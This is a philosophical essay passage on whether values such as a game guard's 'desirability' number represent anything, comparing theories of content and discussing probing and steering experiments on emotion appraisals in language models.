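Internal relations are not enough to make the guard's number about a gate, because we can describe the same program, with no steps changed, as a greenhouse controller.

| Step in the program | As a guard | As a greenhouse controller |
|---|---|---|
| Input 3 arrives | Tom has opened the gate | The wind has opened the vent |
| 0.9 falls to 0.2 | Keeping the gate shut is less likely | Keeping the vent shut is less likely |
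| 0.8 × −0.7 = −0.56 | Setback for the guard's goal | Setback for the controller's goal |
| The list gives 0.5 | Tom wasn't allowed to do that | The wind is above the permitted speed |
| The mean, 0.53, exceeds 0.4 | Anger | Alarm level |
| The program sends output 7 | Challenge Tom | Start the motor that closes the vent |

Nobody would call the controller angry with the wind. But if the internal steps alone fixed the content, nothing would make −0.56 about Tom opening a gate rather than the wind opening a vent. We have changed only the description here, whereas in the earlier example, when the module moved to a display case, somebody connected it to something new.

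Harman replies that the table leaves out half of the role. Input 3 comes from a sensor on a gate, and output 7 goes to a voice that stops people. Once we include these connections, the greenhouse description is false of the guard. If somebody installed the module in a greenhouse, even by accident, −0.56 would be about the vent. Dennett also required somebody to put the module to use, but the use theory requires only the right connections.

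The connections can be fairly indirect. Sloman imagines two machines with similar programs, one with cameras and mechanical arms and the other with only a terminal for communicating. He thinks the second can refer to the same world as the first, like a blind and paralysed person who can talk and listen. But he thinks a symbol needs some causal link to a particular thing, such as the Tower of London, to refer to it. Without any such link, a thinker could have thoughts only about an abstract possible world that happened to fit them. He adds that causal links reduce the ambiguity of reference but never remove it.

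### A gate that is only data

Harman's reply is harder to apply to an ordinary computer game. In such a game, the gate is a record in memory with a field set to "open" or "shut". The guard's sensor is a line of code that reads this field, and its voice is another line that plays a sound and changes where Tom walks. If we rename the records as well, calling the gate a vent and Tom the wind, we redescribe the guard's surroundings along with the guard. Pointing to the sensor then no longer helps, because the sensor connects the guard only to more data.

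Sloman's account suggests an answer, because it allows symbols to refer to things in a virtual world. His easiest case is a computer's own memory, where the causal link is so direct. The guard's number could therefore be about that record, whatever we call it. The record also behaves somewhat like a gate, since other characters can't get past it when it is set to "shut". It would be awkward to call Tom the wind if he carries a key, walks round obstacles and stops when the guard speaks to him. The more such detail the game contains, the fewer other descriptions will fit.

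On this answer, the guard represents at most a virtual gate. Only the player, who sees the pictures, represents the gate as oak or as part of a castle. This seems acceptable, because the guard never has to deal with oak. The sensor error is still possible, because a bug could send the guard an "opened" message while the record is set to "shut".

### Relays and stand-ins

A state can play a role in perception and action without doing anything that counts as representing. The philosopher William Ramsey pressed this point in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) with what philosophers call the job description challenge. As Egan reports it, a mental representation should do something sufficiently like what words or maps do. A state that only passes on the effect of a cause is a "mere causal relay", and calling it a representation explains nothing.

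The typed −0.6 looks like a relay. The author could delete the desirability variable and compute anger from blameworthiness, *B*, alone whenever somebody opens the gate:

$$\text{anger} = 0.3 + \frac{B}{2}$$

With *B* at 0.5, anger is still 0.55. No state in the program now rates the event, and the guard behaves as before.

We could remove the computed −0.56 by similar algebra, but the new rule would still contain the goal weight and the two chances of success. The chances come closer to meeting Ramsey's requirement, since the program keeps a record of how things stood and compares the present with it. If anything in the guard stands in for the gate's prospects, the pair of chances does. Desirability is an intermediate result that would be worth having if several processes needed it.

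Ramsey's own standard can be easy to meet. One of his examples is a toy car that gets through an S-shaped tunnel because its rudder follows a groove of the same shape. He counts the groove as a representation of the tunnel. Egan cites a critic who objected that a key would then represent a lock. She doubts that we can learn much about cognition from such cases. She also warns that any successful explanation of representation, in brains as well as in cars, must end in processes that look like mere relays.

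### Structural correspondence

Ramsey's groove illustrates a family of theories on which a representation's structure matches the structure of what it represents. That structure can be an order rather than a shape. Suppose the computed guard can register three events. Rattling the gate lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8, a broken hinge lowers it to 0.6, and opening the gate lowers it to 0.2. The desirabilities are −0.08, −0.24 and −0.56, so the order of the numbers matches the order of the setbacks by size.

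Such correspondences are easy to find, and most of them are accidental. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) therefore requires the system to exploit them. Its processing must be sensitive to the relation between its internal states, and its success must depend on how well that relation matches the corresponding relation in the world.

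The original guard fails the first part of this requirement because it checks each number against a threshold and never compares events. A guard that can attend to only one event at a time, and always picks the one with the lowest number, would pass both parts. If somebody scrambled the order, it would deal with a rattle while the gate stood open. A typed table with the same three numbers would work equally well until the odds changed, so the requirement doesn't simply favour computed values over typed ones.

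Williams applies this view to language models that handle only text. Abdou and colleagues found that words for similar colours produced similar patterns of activity in several models. But the models might be exploiting a match with how people use colour words, which roughly matches the colours themselves. Merullo and colleagues found some evidence that a model was sensitive to relations. They took the change in activity that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing other countries. This could turn "China" into "Beijing", for example, though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

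To find out what a model's success depends on, Williams proposes adjusting its internal states in two ways, one that improves their match with the actual capitals and one that improves their match with common word pairs, such as "Australia" and "Sydney". The adjustment that helps more should show which correspondence the model exploits. Chen and colleagues had already run a similar test for geography. Pushing a model's states away from a city's true coordinates made the model worse at naming the city's country, but they didn't test a rival correspondence with word use.

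The proposed experiment needs a standard of success, which Williams takes from the model's training history. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, few people had heard, and a model still named Warsaw as the capital. If developers trained the model only to predict the next word, the answer is a success, because most people would still write "Warsaw". If they then tuned it on human ratings of helpfulness and honesty, Williams thinks its task can include getting the facts right, in which case the answer is a failure. So two models with the same internal structure might differ in whether they had made a mistake, because they were trained differently.

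This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks present role is enough for representation. The guard that attends to the lowest number exploits a correspondence if its task is to deal with the worst threat to the gate, but the correspondence doesn't show that this is its task. A use theorist who won't appeal to the guard's history has to identify the task from what the guard does now, or let an observer choose it.

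Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) openly make the second choice in *Use and usability*. They review how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation", and distinguish three levels. At the first, a representation is any state that carries information. At the second, the information is also relevant to a goal or in a format the system could use. At the third, the state actually affects what the system does. They don't rank the levels, because each suits different research.

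The desirability variable in either guard can meet all three conditions. It normally carries information about the gate, in a format that the anger rule can use, and the rule does use it. For Baker and colleagues, a user is any process or entity that takes in the representation and performs the task in question, so both the anger rule and the whole guard can be users. But they accept that what a state represents depends on which task we have in mind, and that there may be several legitimate answers. They also find it plausible that a system could have representations at all three levels without having a mind.

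### Whether the guard has made a mistake

When the sensor misfires, the guard behaves as if the gate were open. At the review's third level, this counts as misrepresentation, as does a hand grasping at thin air because some internal state had the effect that a solid object would normally have. If the sensor usually works, a use theorist can reasonably agree that −0.56 is false on this occasion.

But the theorist has to explain why the usual cases help to fix the state's meaning and this one doesn't. If every use of a state helps to fix its meaning, no use can be a misuse, and the theory has the same problem as the toy account. Sloman suggests linking truth to success in the present, so that true beliefs are generally the ones that enable an agent to satisfy its desires by planning. This could work for a machine with desires and plans, but the guard has only a weight of 0.8 and a rule for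 challenging people.

A permanent fault is a harder problem for this view. Suppose the sensor now fires whenever the wind blows, and only then. The value −0.56 now goes with wind, but it still triggers a challenge that would make sense only if somebody had opened the gate. Some theorists split meaning into an internal role and a connection to things in the world, but they then need a way to decide which takes precedence when the two conflict. The designer's intention would settle this, and the years when the sensor worked might too, but a pure theory of present role excludes both.

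If a state's meaning is its role, then the guard rates the opening as good, because the +0.6 prevents anger and lets Tom pass, as any positive desirability would in this guard. The wrong sign may then be only the author's mistake in building a guard that welcomes an open gate, and not a mistake by the guard. The guard still stores a blameworthiness of 0.5, so it resembles a sentry who thinks Tom was wrong to open the gate but is glad he did. In the computed version, a goal weight of −0.8 would have much the same effect, and it would be even more natural to say that this guard wants the gate open.

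The case is different if the +0.6 is part of a larger program. Imagine a guard that bars the gate every evening, oils the lock and chases away anyone who tries the handle, but has one entry that rates the gate opening at +0.6. Most of the guard's behavior suggests that it wants the gate shut. A use theorist could call the entry a mistake because it clashes with the rest, or could say that the guard has conflicting wants, as people often do. The pattern of use fits both descriptions, and no process in the guard treats the clash as an error.

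## The view that content requires norms of the agent's own

Nothing in the original guard responds to a mistake. If +0.6 is the wrong value for an open gate, it is wrong because of what the author intended, what task an observer has picked, or how the rest of the program works. Some philosophers and roboticists conclude that the value isn't wrong *for the guard*, and that a state that can't be wrong for an agent has no content for that agent.

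Proponents of this view make two different demands that are easily confused. The first is detection: the agent must have some way to find out that one of its own states was mistaken. The second is stakes: things must be able to go well or badly for the agent itself. A program that compares its weather forecasts with the next day's weather and adjusts itself has detection but not stakes, because bad weather cannot harm it.

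### Error that the system can detect

In *The Emergence of Representation in Autonomous Embodied Agents*, the cognitive scientist Bickhard starts from the practical problem of what an agent should do next. In perfectly reliable surroundings, each input could simply trigger one response. But a frog's tongue flick may miss the fly, and the frog may then do best to flick again or try something else. To do either, it has to register whether the flick worked.

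Bickhard is trying to explain representation, so his theory would be circular if the frog had to represent success, for instance as a fly in its mouth. He avoids this by making the outcome an internal state. The system has one pointer to something it could do, such as flicking its tongue, and another to the internal state that should follow if the flick goes well. It doesn't have to represent that state, only to react differently depending on whether it enters it.

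Flicking leads to the expected state only in some surroundings. The frog pairs the flick with that outcome, and in doing so presupposes that it is in such surroundings. On Bickhard's theory, this presupposition is the content, which is true if the frog is in such surroundings and false otherwise. If the frog flicks and the expected state doesn't follow, the frog itself has detected, at least fallibly, that the presupposition was false.

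Bickhard argues that the theories of Fodor, Dretske and Millikan can't explain representation for the agent itself, or how an agent learns from its mistakes. On those theories, he says, finding an error means comparing what triggered a state with what should have triggered it. What should have triggered it depends on evolutionary history or, for Fodor, on how some possible triggers depend on others. An outside observer might be able to make the comparison, but a frog knows nothing about the history of its fly detectors.

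Bickhard is surely right that an agent can't learn from a mistake unless it registers that something has gone wrong, but that doesn't show that an agent must be able to register a mistake to make one. A frog also doesn't need to know its history to notice an empty mouth. Millikan could say that the frog registers the empty mouth as Bickhard describes, and that its history explains why an empty mouth counts as a failure. Bickhard's frog doesn't compare its state with the world either. It can tell from its empty mouth only that something went wrong, which might be that it snapped at a pellet or that a real fly got away.

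Some defenders of structural correspondence include the same condition in a longer list. Paweł Gładziejewski sets four criteria for a state to represent something: the state structurally matches the thing, this match is used to guide behaviour, the system can use the state when the thing is absent, and the system can detect a mismatch between the two.

The standard example is the map of its surroundings that a rat seems to have in its brain. The connections between certain cells match distances between places. The rat uses these connections to get around, and can plan a route with them before it sets off. The map changes when it leads the rat the wrong way.

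Defenders of this account usually present the four criteria as enough for one kind of representation, and leave open whether there are others. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, similarly limits her question to states whose failures the system recognises within its own organisation, and allows that weaker notions of representation are legitimate elsewhere. A state in the guard could fail these conditions and still represent something in a weaker sense. A critic who says it represents nothing for the guard needs Bickhard's stronger claim that other theories leave out representation for the agent altogether.

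### A guard that corrects itself

The original guard never rechecks the gate, so it can't detect that its value of −0.56 was mistaken in the sensor-error case. On Bickhard's view, this is a problem even when the sensor works, because a state can be correct for the guard only if it can also be wrong for the guard.

Suppose the author of the computed guard adds a counter to the latch, which advances whenever the gate really opens, and a routine that reads the counter at dawn. The chance of 0.2 now works as a prediction that, after an alarm, the gate will turn out to have stayed shut one time in five. Let $p$ be this chance, and let $o$ be 1 if the counter hasn't moved and 0 if it has. On the morning after an alarm, the routine revises the chance:

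$$p_{\text{new}} = p + 0.25\,(o - p)$$

If the sensor keeps raising the alarm while the gate stays shut, the guard changes like this:

| Alarm | $p$ before | Desirability | Anger | Guard's behaviour | $p$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | −0.56 | 0.53 | challenges Tom | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.4 | −0.40 | 0.45 | challenges Tom | 0.55 |
| Third | 0.55 | −0.28 | 0.39 | lets Tom pass | 0.66 |

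After two false alarms, the guard leaves Tom alone. If someone then repairs the sensor, Tom can actually open the gate once before the guard starts challenging him again.

This seems to meet the demand for detection. The guard itself reads the counter and expects it to have moved. If it hasn't, the guard registers the failure and changes its own rule.

But the author has to choose the check carefully. If the guard looked only at whether the gate was shut at dawn, a challenge that made Tom shut it again would count as a false alarm, and the guard would gradually learn to ignore him.

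The routine also can't detect a mistake in the goal's weight. Suppose the author has set the weight to −0.8, so that an open gate pleases the guard, and Tom opens it. The counter moves, the chance drops from 0.2 to 0.15, and desirability rises from +0.56 to +0.60. The guard now predicts better and is more pleased. The weight doesn't predict anything, so no reading of the counter could show that it is wrong.

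The typed guard's +0.6 is easier to correct if the author also stores a goal weight of 0.8 and the earlier chance of 0.9. Once the gate has opened, the routine can calculate that the entry should have been 0.8 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.72. If it moves the entry a quarter of the way towards −0.72 each time, Tom gets through four times and the guard challenges him on the fifth. A process in the guard now treats the +0.6 as an error, but it relies on the 0.8, which the author typed in.

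### How much detection is enough

Bickhard thinks that relatively simple organisms and some robots already have representations in his sense, but other simple organisms are a problem for him. Dretske's ocean bacteria, at least as philosophers tell the story, follow a bar magnet upwards and die without ever registering that anything is wrong. If their internal magnets misrepresent the direction of oxygen-free sediment, then representation doesn't require the ability to detect error. A defender of that requirement can reply that the magnets never represented anything, which is not an absurd claim about a bacterium.

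It is harder to deny that desert ants represent something. A foraging ant keeps track of the direction and distance to its nest, and biologists commonly describe this as a representation. If somebody moves the ant some metres, it walks the direction and distance that would have taken it home from where it was picked up. It can't tell on the way that it is wrong. When it finds no nest it begins to search, so it does register a failure, though perhaps not which of its states was at fault.

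If the requirement is that an agent can trace a failure to a particular state, the ant may not meet it, and neither may much of human vision. Two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in different directions still look unequal after someone has measured them. The person has found the error, but their visual system still produces it. If the person's discovery is enough, a critic might ask why the author's discovery of a wrong sign in the guard isn't enough too. The obvious answer is that the author isn't part of the guard, but whether that answer works depends on where the agent ends, which Bickhard's argument about detection doesn't establish.

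If registering any failure is enough, the ant and the self-correcting guard both meet the requirement. Lack of detection is then an objection only to particular OCC programs, and a programmer could quickly fix them.

### Fungus Eaters

The self-correcting guard is no worse off when its predictions are wrong. If the gate stays open all night, the only effects on the guard are that a counter advances and a number changes. People who think content requires stakes want an agent that is worse off when it is wrong.

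Pfeifer (1994), in *The "Fungus Eater Approach" to Emotion*, complained that years of research on human emotion had produced virtually no consensus. He proposed experimenting with autonomous robots instead, to understand the foundations of what one might want to call emotional processes. He named his robots after the Fungus Eater, a creature that the psychologist Masanao Toda invented in 1961. It collects uranium ore on a distant planet and feeds on a fungus that grows there. Everything it does uses energy, even thinking, and it dies if its store of fungus runs out.

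*Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter from a textbook by Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, applies the idea to working robots. A robot that collects soda cans has to keep its battery charged without human help. Cans pile up while it charges, and if it charges for too long, there may be more than it can ever clear. If it never charges, it will run out of power. The chapter also warns that a "task" such as collecting cans is an observer's summary of what the robot does, and that the robot needn't represent it.

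There is some doubt about whose survival was at stake in Toda's original version. Pfeifer and Scheier say that the Fungus Eater is too far away for remote control, but admit in a note that Toda may not agree with their interpretation. Kaiser and Wehrle, in *Emotion research and AI*, reproduce Toda's instructions, which tell a human player to operate the robot from a console. In that version, the player is the one who minds if the robot starves. Toda later described, but never implemented, an emotional Fungus Eater with "urges" such as fear and anger. Situations that bear on a vital concern activate these urges.

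Enactivists trace the mind to the way living things keep themselves alive, so for them even a robot with a battery may have nothing at stake. Roboticists who work with embodied agents often let the designer choose what a robot values. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, argue that values from outside can't make anything meaningful to the robot. They ask how to design a system for which features of the world are significant "from the system perspective itself". The guard's weight of 0.8 is a clear case of a value from outside, and the self-correcting routine doesn't change it.

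### Needs that a programmer can type

The author could make the goal's weight depend on the guard's own condition. Suppose the guard has a battery that recharges only while the gate is shut, and the guard stops when the battery is empty. A new rule sets the goal's weight to 1 minus the charge. When the battery is at 20%, the weight is 0.8 and the guard rates the opening of the gate at −0.56. At 90%, the weight is 0.1 and the rating is −0.07.

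An enactivist can reply that the author has only moved the typed value elsewhere, because somebody still decided that a low charge should raise the weight. The author could have set the weight equal to the charge, so that the guard gave the least weight to the gate when it most needed the gate shut. That guard would soon stop, which seems to make the setting wrong by a standard that the author didn't supply. But in a video game the battery is also a stored number, and the guard stops at zero only because another rule makes it stop.

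An experiment in Cañamero (2019), *Embodied Robot Models for Interdisciplinary Emotion Research*, shows the difference between a real need and one that exists only in the program. A humanoid Nao robot had to keep its "energy" and "hydration" within limits by finding coloured balls that stood for food and water, and it "died" if it failed. The robot's actual battery would run down whatever its programmers wrote, but a Nao doesn't drink, so it needed water only because they had written that need into its program.

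Someone who demands stakes could therefore say that a need is the agent's own if neglecting it stops the agent. This is rather generous, since a phone that dims its screen when the battery is low would then have something at stake. A stricter answer would exclude the phone, because it stays intact with a flat battery and works again when somebody charges it. An organism can't wait like that, because its activity continually repairs and replaces the parts that carry it out.

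Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, finds such a basis for norms in thermodynamics. On his account, a process has a function if it helps to maintain a system that would otherwise run down, and representation emerges in a particular kind of function. The two demands are then connected, since an error matters because of its effect on a system that has to keep itself going. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that some robots already had representations, because those robots presumably didn't maintain themselves.

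A candle flame also lasts only as long as it burns, and its heat melts the wax that feeds it. Yet, as *Living systems* points out, nobody says that a flame values the oxygen it depends on. One reply is that the system must also be able to switch between ways of maintaining itself. A flame can't do anything different when oxygen runs low, whereas many bacteria keep swimming straight while food is increasing and change direction more often when it isn't.

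With this addition, the answer excludes the guard and the flame but includes the bacterium. However, it no longer has much to do with hand-coding. The bacterium didn't choose to go towards sugar any more than the guard chose 0.8, so the problem with the guard's value can't be that it came from elsewhere. The guard lacks a body that depends on its getting things right, and no choice of variables would give it one.

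### Whether stakes bear on content

Even if the guard had something to lose, this might not help make −0.56 about the gate. Cañamero describes a "prey" robot that shares an arena with a "predator" robot of the same speed. When the prey registered only actual damage, it reacted too late and rarely got away. Her group added a simulated hormone that builds up as the predator comes near, fades slowly, and raises the damage that the prey perceives. The prey then perceived damage before there was any, kept its distance, and survived more easily.

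If survival sets the standard, the raised reading is right, even though it is false as a reading of damage. It may well be true if we say it represents danger instead. But we reach that answer by asking what the robot's avoidance needs in order to succeed. This is Millikan's method, and it works equally well for a robot with nothing at stake. In another of Cañamero's experiments, a constant, moderate level of "pleasure" gave a robot its best chance of survival in some environments, although the pleasure was unrelated to whether the robot was satisfying its needs. So a value can help an agent survive without tracking anything.

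People can also be wrong about things that make no difference to them. A sentry who thinks a gate has twelve planks is mistaken if it has eleven, even if nothing he needs depends on the number. A defender of the view might reply that the sentry could only have learned to think about gates in a life where some things mattered to him. That may be true, but then stakes are part of how an agent comes to have thoughts, and they don't determine what each thought is about. Many enactivists wouldn't mind this conclusion, because they reject the idea that minds work by representing things and never meant to offer a theory of content.

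Stakes matter more for the word "desirability". A value of −0.56 could mean that a goal with a weight of 0.8 has become less likely to succeed, or that the opening of the gate is bad *for the guard*. If the guard has nothing to lose, the first can still be true, but the second is always false, however well the sensor works. The number could still have the second meaning, just as a person can believe that a ghost is after him when there are no ghosts. But the first, weaker meaning already explains everything the guard does with the number, so there is little reason to attribute the second.

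## Tests that separate the views, and evidence from learned appraisals

People can agree on every line of the guard's code and still disagree about what −0.56 represents. Most of their disagreements come down to four questions:

- If two states now play exactly the same role, can their histories give them different contents?
- Is a norm that comes from a designer enough to make a state correct or mistaken?
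- Does an agent have to be able to detect its own errors?
- Does content explain anything that the computation and the facts about its surroundings leave unexplained?

Theorists combine these answers in different ways. Millikan thinks history matters, but she doesn't require a beaver to detect its own false alarms. Bickhard does require detection, and he thinks appeals to history leave out the agent. Egan and the use theorists can both ignore history, but a use theorist thinks −0.56 really has content, whereas Egan thinks the content belongs to a gloss.

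Applied to the guard, the five positions give roughly these verdicts:

| Position | Typed guard | Computed guard | Sensor error | Sign error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The variables are labels | a number with a name | a number whose name fits better | a mistake only relative to a task we pick | the author's slip |
| Design gives a function | whatever job the author gave the entry, perhaps only convincing the player | a setback of a certain size, if rating setbacks is the rule's job | false | false, if the author meant to mark the event as bad |
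| The consumer fixes content | somebody has opened the gate | a goal is under serious threat | false, because a challenge needs a real opening | false if some routine uses positive values, otherwise a missing representation |
| Present role is enough | little more than a relay | a setback at the gate | false, if the sensor usually works | no mistake, since this guard welcomes an open gate |
| The agent needs its own norms | nothing for the guard | nothing for the guard, unless it can check its predictions | no mistake for the guard | no mistake for the guard |

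The sign error separates the positions better than the sensor error does. Under three of the positions, the sensor error can make −0.56 false. In the sign error, only a norm for evaluating the event could make +0.6 wrong, and the positions differ on where such a norm could come from.

### The learned twin

To isolate the question about history, imagine a second guard that nobody gave a desirability formula. A learning routine varies the formula that turns the odds into a rating, and the guard practises on thousands of simulated evenings. It gains a point for challenging somebody who has opened the gate and loses one for challenging anybody else. The routine keeps the variations that raise the score. It ends up with 0.8 times the change in the chance of success, which is exactly the hand-written rule, and the developer then switches the learning off. Both guards now run the same steps and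 store −0.56 when Tom opens the gate. (The match is partly luck. When the chance falls by 0.7, any multiplier above about 0.43 leads to a challenge and earns the same score.)

Dretske allowed artefacts content of their own only through learning, so of the twins' two numbers, only the learned −0.56 could have any. Shea must also distinguish the twins, but less sharply. Both guards can have the task function of stopping people at the gate, and both numbers can represent the same setback. But the hand-written number's content depends on its designer's mind, while the learned number's can come from feedback.

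Use theorists must treat the twins alike because the twins have the same role. Egan must too, because the twins perform the same computation in the same surroundings. Once learning is turned off, Bickhard also has no reason to distinguish them, because neither can detect its own errors.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use Swampman to raise this question about language models. They note that a theory that grounds content only in evolutionary history will struggle with any language model. Such a theory would also deny content to both guards. They prefer Shea's approach, but they list learning and design side by side as sources of function, and the twins differ in which of these gives them their function.

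The learned twin may still depend on its designer's choices, since somebody decided that stopping Tom was worth a point, just as somebody decided that the gate was worth 0.8. Shea's example of the clapping child shows that feedback can come from another person and still give behaviour a function. But the child differs from the guard in presumably wanting the smile, while the guard doesn't want points.

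The choice of feedback can also change what the number is supposed to do. Suppose a third guard learns only to copy the hand-written guard's ratings and ends up with the same code. If the original has the sign error, training rewards the copy for storing +0.6, so +0.6 is correct by the standard of that training. The guard that learned by stopping people could never have settled on +0.6, because that value would have made it let everybody through. If it stores +0.6 today, something must have corrupted it, and someone who holds a historical theory can say that it now fails at something it used to do.

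For people who think norms come from history, the guards' history affects which mistakes are possible. But it has no effect on what the guards do from now on, so if the developer lost the records, no experiment on the running programs could reveal which guard was which.

### Harding's criteria

Experiments can still show what a state does. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three conditions on representation that many philosophers accept and worked out how to test for them in a language-processing system. She presents them as building blocks for a theory rather than necessary and sufficient conditions, and hopes that theorists who emphasise producers, consumers or conceptual roles can all adapt them.

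In her set-up, a system performs a task, which consists of some inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The earlier part of the system turns an input into a list of numbers called activations, and the later part turns these into an output. She asks whether the activations represent some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun.

*Information* requires the activations to carry information about the property. To check this, an experimenter trains a probe, a separate classifier that receives only the activations and tries to predict the property. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activations, the information is

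$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before we know the activations, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The probe's expected loss, a measure of its errors, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. So the lower the loss, the more information about the property the activations must carry.

*Use* requires the system to rely on that information to perform the task. To test for use, the experimenter alters the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, while their predictions about other properties stay roughly the same. If the output gets worse, the system was using the information.

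*Misrepresentation* requires that the activations could in principle be wrong about the property. To test for it, the experimenter changes the activations to match the correct answer. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that we suspect it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. We can test this by altering the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the activations had misrepresented the word.

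*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the third condition as redundant for its purposes, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. But the condition is hard to drop for the guard because, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, Dretske defines information so that a state can't carry false information. Information in that sense couldn't be what makes the −0.56 in the sensor error false.

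### The tests applied to the guard

Suppose Tom opens the gate on 50 of 100 evenings and walks past it on the other 50. The computed guard stores −0.56 when the sensor reports an opening and 0 when it doesn't.

We can *decode* the number by using it to predict whether the gate is open. Before seeing the number, we have one bit of uncertainty per evening. With a perfect sensor, the number removes all of it. If the sensor is wrong on one evening in ten, about 0.47 bits remain, so the number provides about 0.53 bits of information. Decoding can't reveal the sign error, because +0.6 and −0.6 are equally informative.

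Next, we can *alter* the number by replacing it each evening with a random pick from −0.56 and 0. The guard now misses about half of the fifty openings. It still doesn't challenge anyone who walks past, because without blameworthiness its anger stays below the threshold. It handles about 75 evenings correctly instead of 100, so it was using the number. But the typed guard would do equally badly, even though its −0.6 is little more than a relay, so passing the test doesn't answer Ramsey's complaint.

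We should also check that we altered the right property. With the goal's weight fixed at 0.8, we can't change the information the number carries about the gate without changing the information it carries about the threat to the goal. Harding accepts that in such a case it may be indeterminate which property the activations represent, which is the same problem as in the frog example. Varying the goal's weight as well helps to separate the two properties.

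If we *remove a consumer* by disconnecting the rule that picks an action, the guard scowls at Tom but lets him through. Decoding still works perfectly. A use theorist would say the number's meaning has changed with its role, while a historical theorist can say the number means what it always did and the guard is broken. Both expect the same behaviour, so we can't use the experiment to decide between them.

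Finally, we can *feed it false input* by making the sensor report an opening while the gate is shut. The guard then challenges Tom, who is innocent. If we correct desirability from −0.56 to 0, the guard leaves him alone. Since the correction improves what the guard does, Harding's test classifies −0.56 as a misrepresentation. Correcting the sign error, from +0.6 to −0.6, likewise makes the guard challenge a man who really has opened the gate.

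Whether the second change is an improvement depends on the measure of success, which the experimenter has to supply before the test begins. The test therefore assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether a designer's norm is enough. Although an intervention can show that a system uses a state, it can't show that a norm from outside is insufficient.

The original guard and the self-correcting one handle false input differently. Everybody accepts this, and Bickhard and his opponents disagree only about whether the difference matters to content.

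### Appraisals that grew out of learning

Researchers had let programs learn parts of their appraisals well before language models. Seif El-Nasr, Yen and Ioerger (2000) contrasted their model, FLAME, with earlier ones, which often relied on fixed rules or knowledge supplied by designers. FLAME uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to turn events into emotions. It also learns patterns of events, associations between objects, and expectations. In a simulated pet, this learning was crucial to how believable users found the pet's behaviour. The result supports learning as a way to build a convincing character, but it doesn't show whether the pet's appraisals concerned its own goals, because the study measured success by users' impressions.

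Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016), in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, came closer to the learned twin. They asked what information would best supplement the limited senses of an agent that learns from rewards. Their agents hunted prey in a grid world, and each had a reward formula that combined quantities such as how often it had visited a place, the estimated value of an action, or the apparent distance to a goal. The researchers counted the prey each agent caught, kept the best formulas, and recombined and mutated the rest.

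Five signals emerged from the successful formulas:

- *fitness*, the estimated external reward for an action
- *value*, its estimated long-term worth
- *advantage*, how good it is compared with the best available action
- *predictability*, how likely it is to lead to a particular next state
- *novelty*, a negative measure of how unfamiliar a state is.

In a second experiment, Sequeira and colleagues used weighted sums of the five signals as rewards in larger and harder environments modelled on Pac-Man. The signals guided learning better than the external reward alone. The researchers only afterwards compared the signals with the dimensions that psychologists use to describe human appraisal, and they found similarities.

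The guard's desirability variable has something in common with the first three signals. None of the five signals corresponds to blameworthiness, which is unsurprising because the agents' task was to catch prey and involved no one they could blame.

The experiment matters most to people who think selection can give a state its function, because the routine kept these formulas for what they did. But the designers still chose the measure of success and the ingredients. If they let an agent's formula use the number of visits to a place, they have already supplied much of novelty. The experiment also doesn't count against the use theorist, since an engineer could have typed in the same formulas and got the same hunting.

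### Appraisals in language models

The best evidence about learned appraisals now comes from large language models, in which nobody hand-coded a desirability value. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) used 6,800 short descriptions of events. People had said which of 13 emotions they felt during each event and had rated it on 23 appraisal variables, including how pleasant it was and whether they or someone else had been responsible. The researchers then asked ten models from five developers to name the emotion.

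A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the model's activations. Probes could read the emotion from the models' activations, and their accuracy levelled off around the middle layers (by layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model). The researchers could also transfer the emotion by copying activations from one description into the processing of another, and copying the output of particular components worked best in the middle layers.

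For the appraisals, they fitted a line to people's ratings of each variable. This gave them a direction in the activations for pleasantness, another for the responsibility of others, and so on. They isolated the part of each direction that didn't overlap with the other appraisals and added it to the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, a procedure called steering:

$$x \leftarrow x + \beta \, \frac{z_a}{\lVert z_a \rVert}$$

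Here *x* is the list of activations, $z_a$ is the isolated direction for appraisal *a*, and β sets the strength of the push. At layer 9, increasing pleasantness produced more answers of joy and pride. Increasing others' responsibility produced more anger, and decreasing it produced more guilt. Appraisal theory predicts this pattern.

Results from the other layers show why Harding separates information from use. Probes found the appraisals most clearly near the final layers, but steering there had no effect on the answer. Someone who had only decoded the activations would have looked for the appraisals in the wrong layers.

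Tak and colleagues steered appraisals in only one small model, and they admit that appraisals in that model may merely correlate with emotions, or that emotions may cause the appraisals. They also report inconsistent results for steering towards pleasantness and the responsibility of others together, with more pride and no more joy in the main text but more joy in a caption. More joy would be less surprising, because people mostly feel pride over what they have done themselves.

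They also analysed only the descriptions on which a model agreed with the person, at least 2,700 for each model. That suits a study of how models succeed, but it leaves out the failures on which Harding's test of misrepresentation could be tried. The model was also inferring how somebody else appraised an event, so its pleasantness direction, if it represents anything, represents what was pleasant for the person in the description. The guard's desirability variable, however, is supposed to rate events against the guard's own goal.

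### Emotion concepts in Claude

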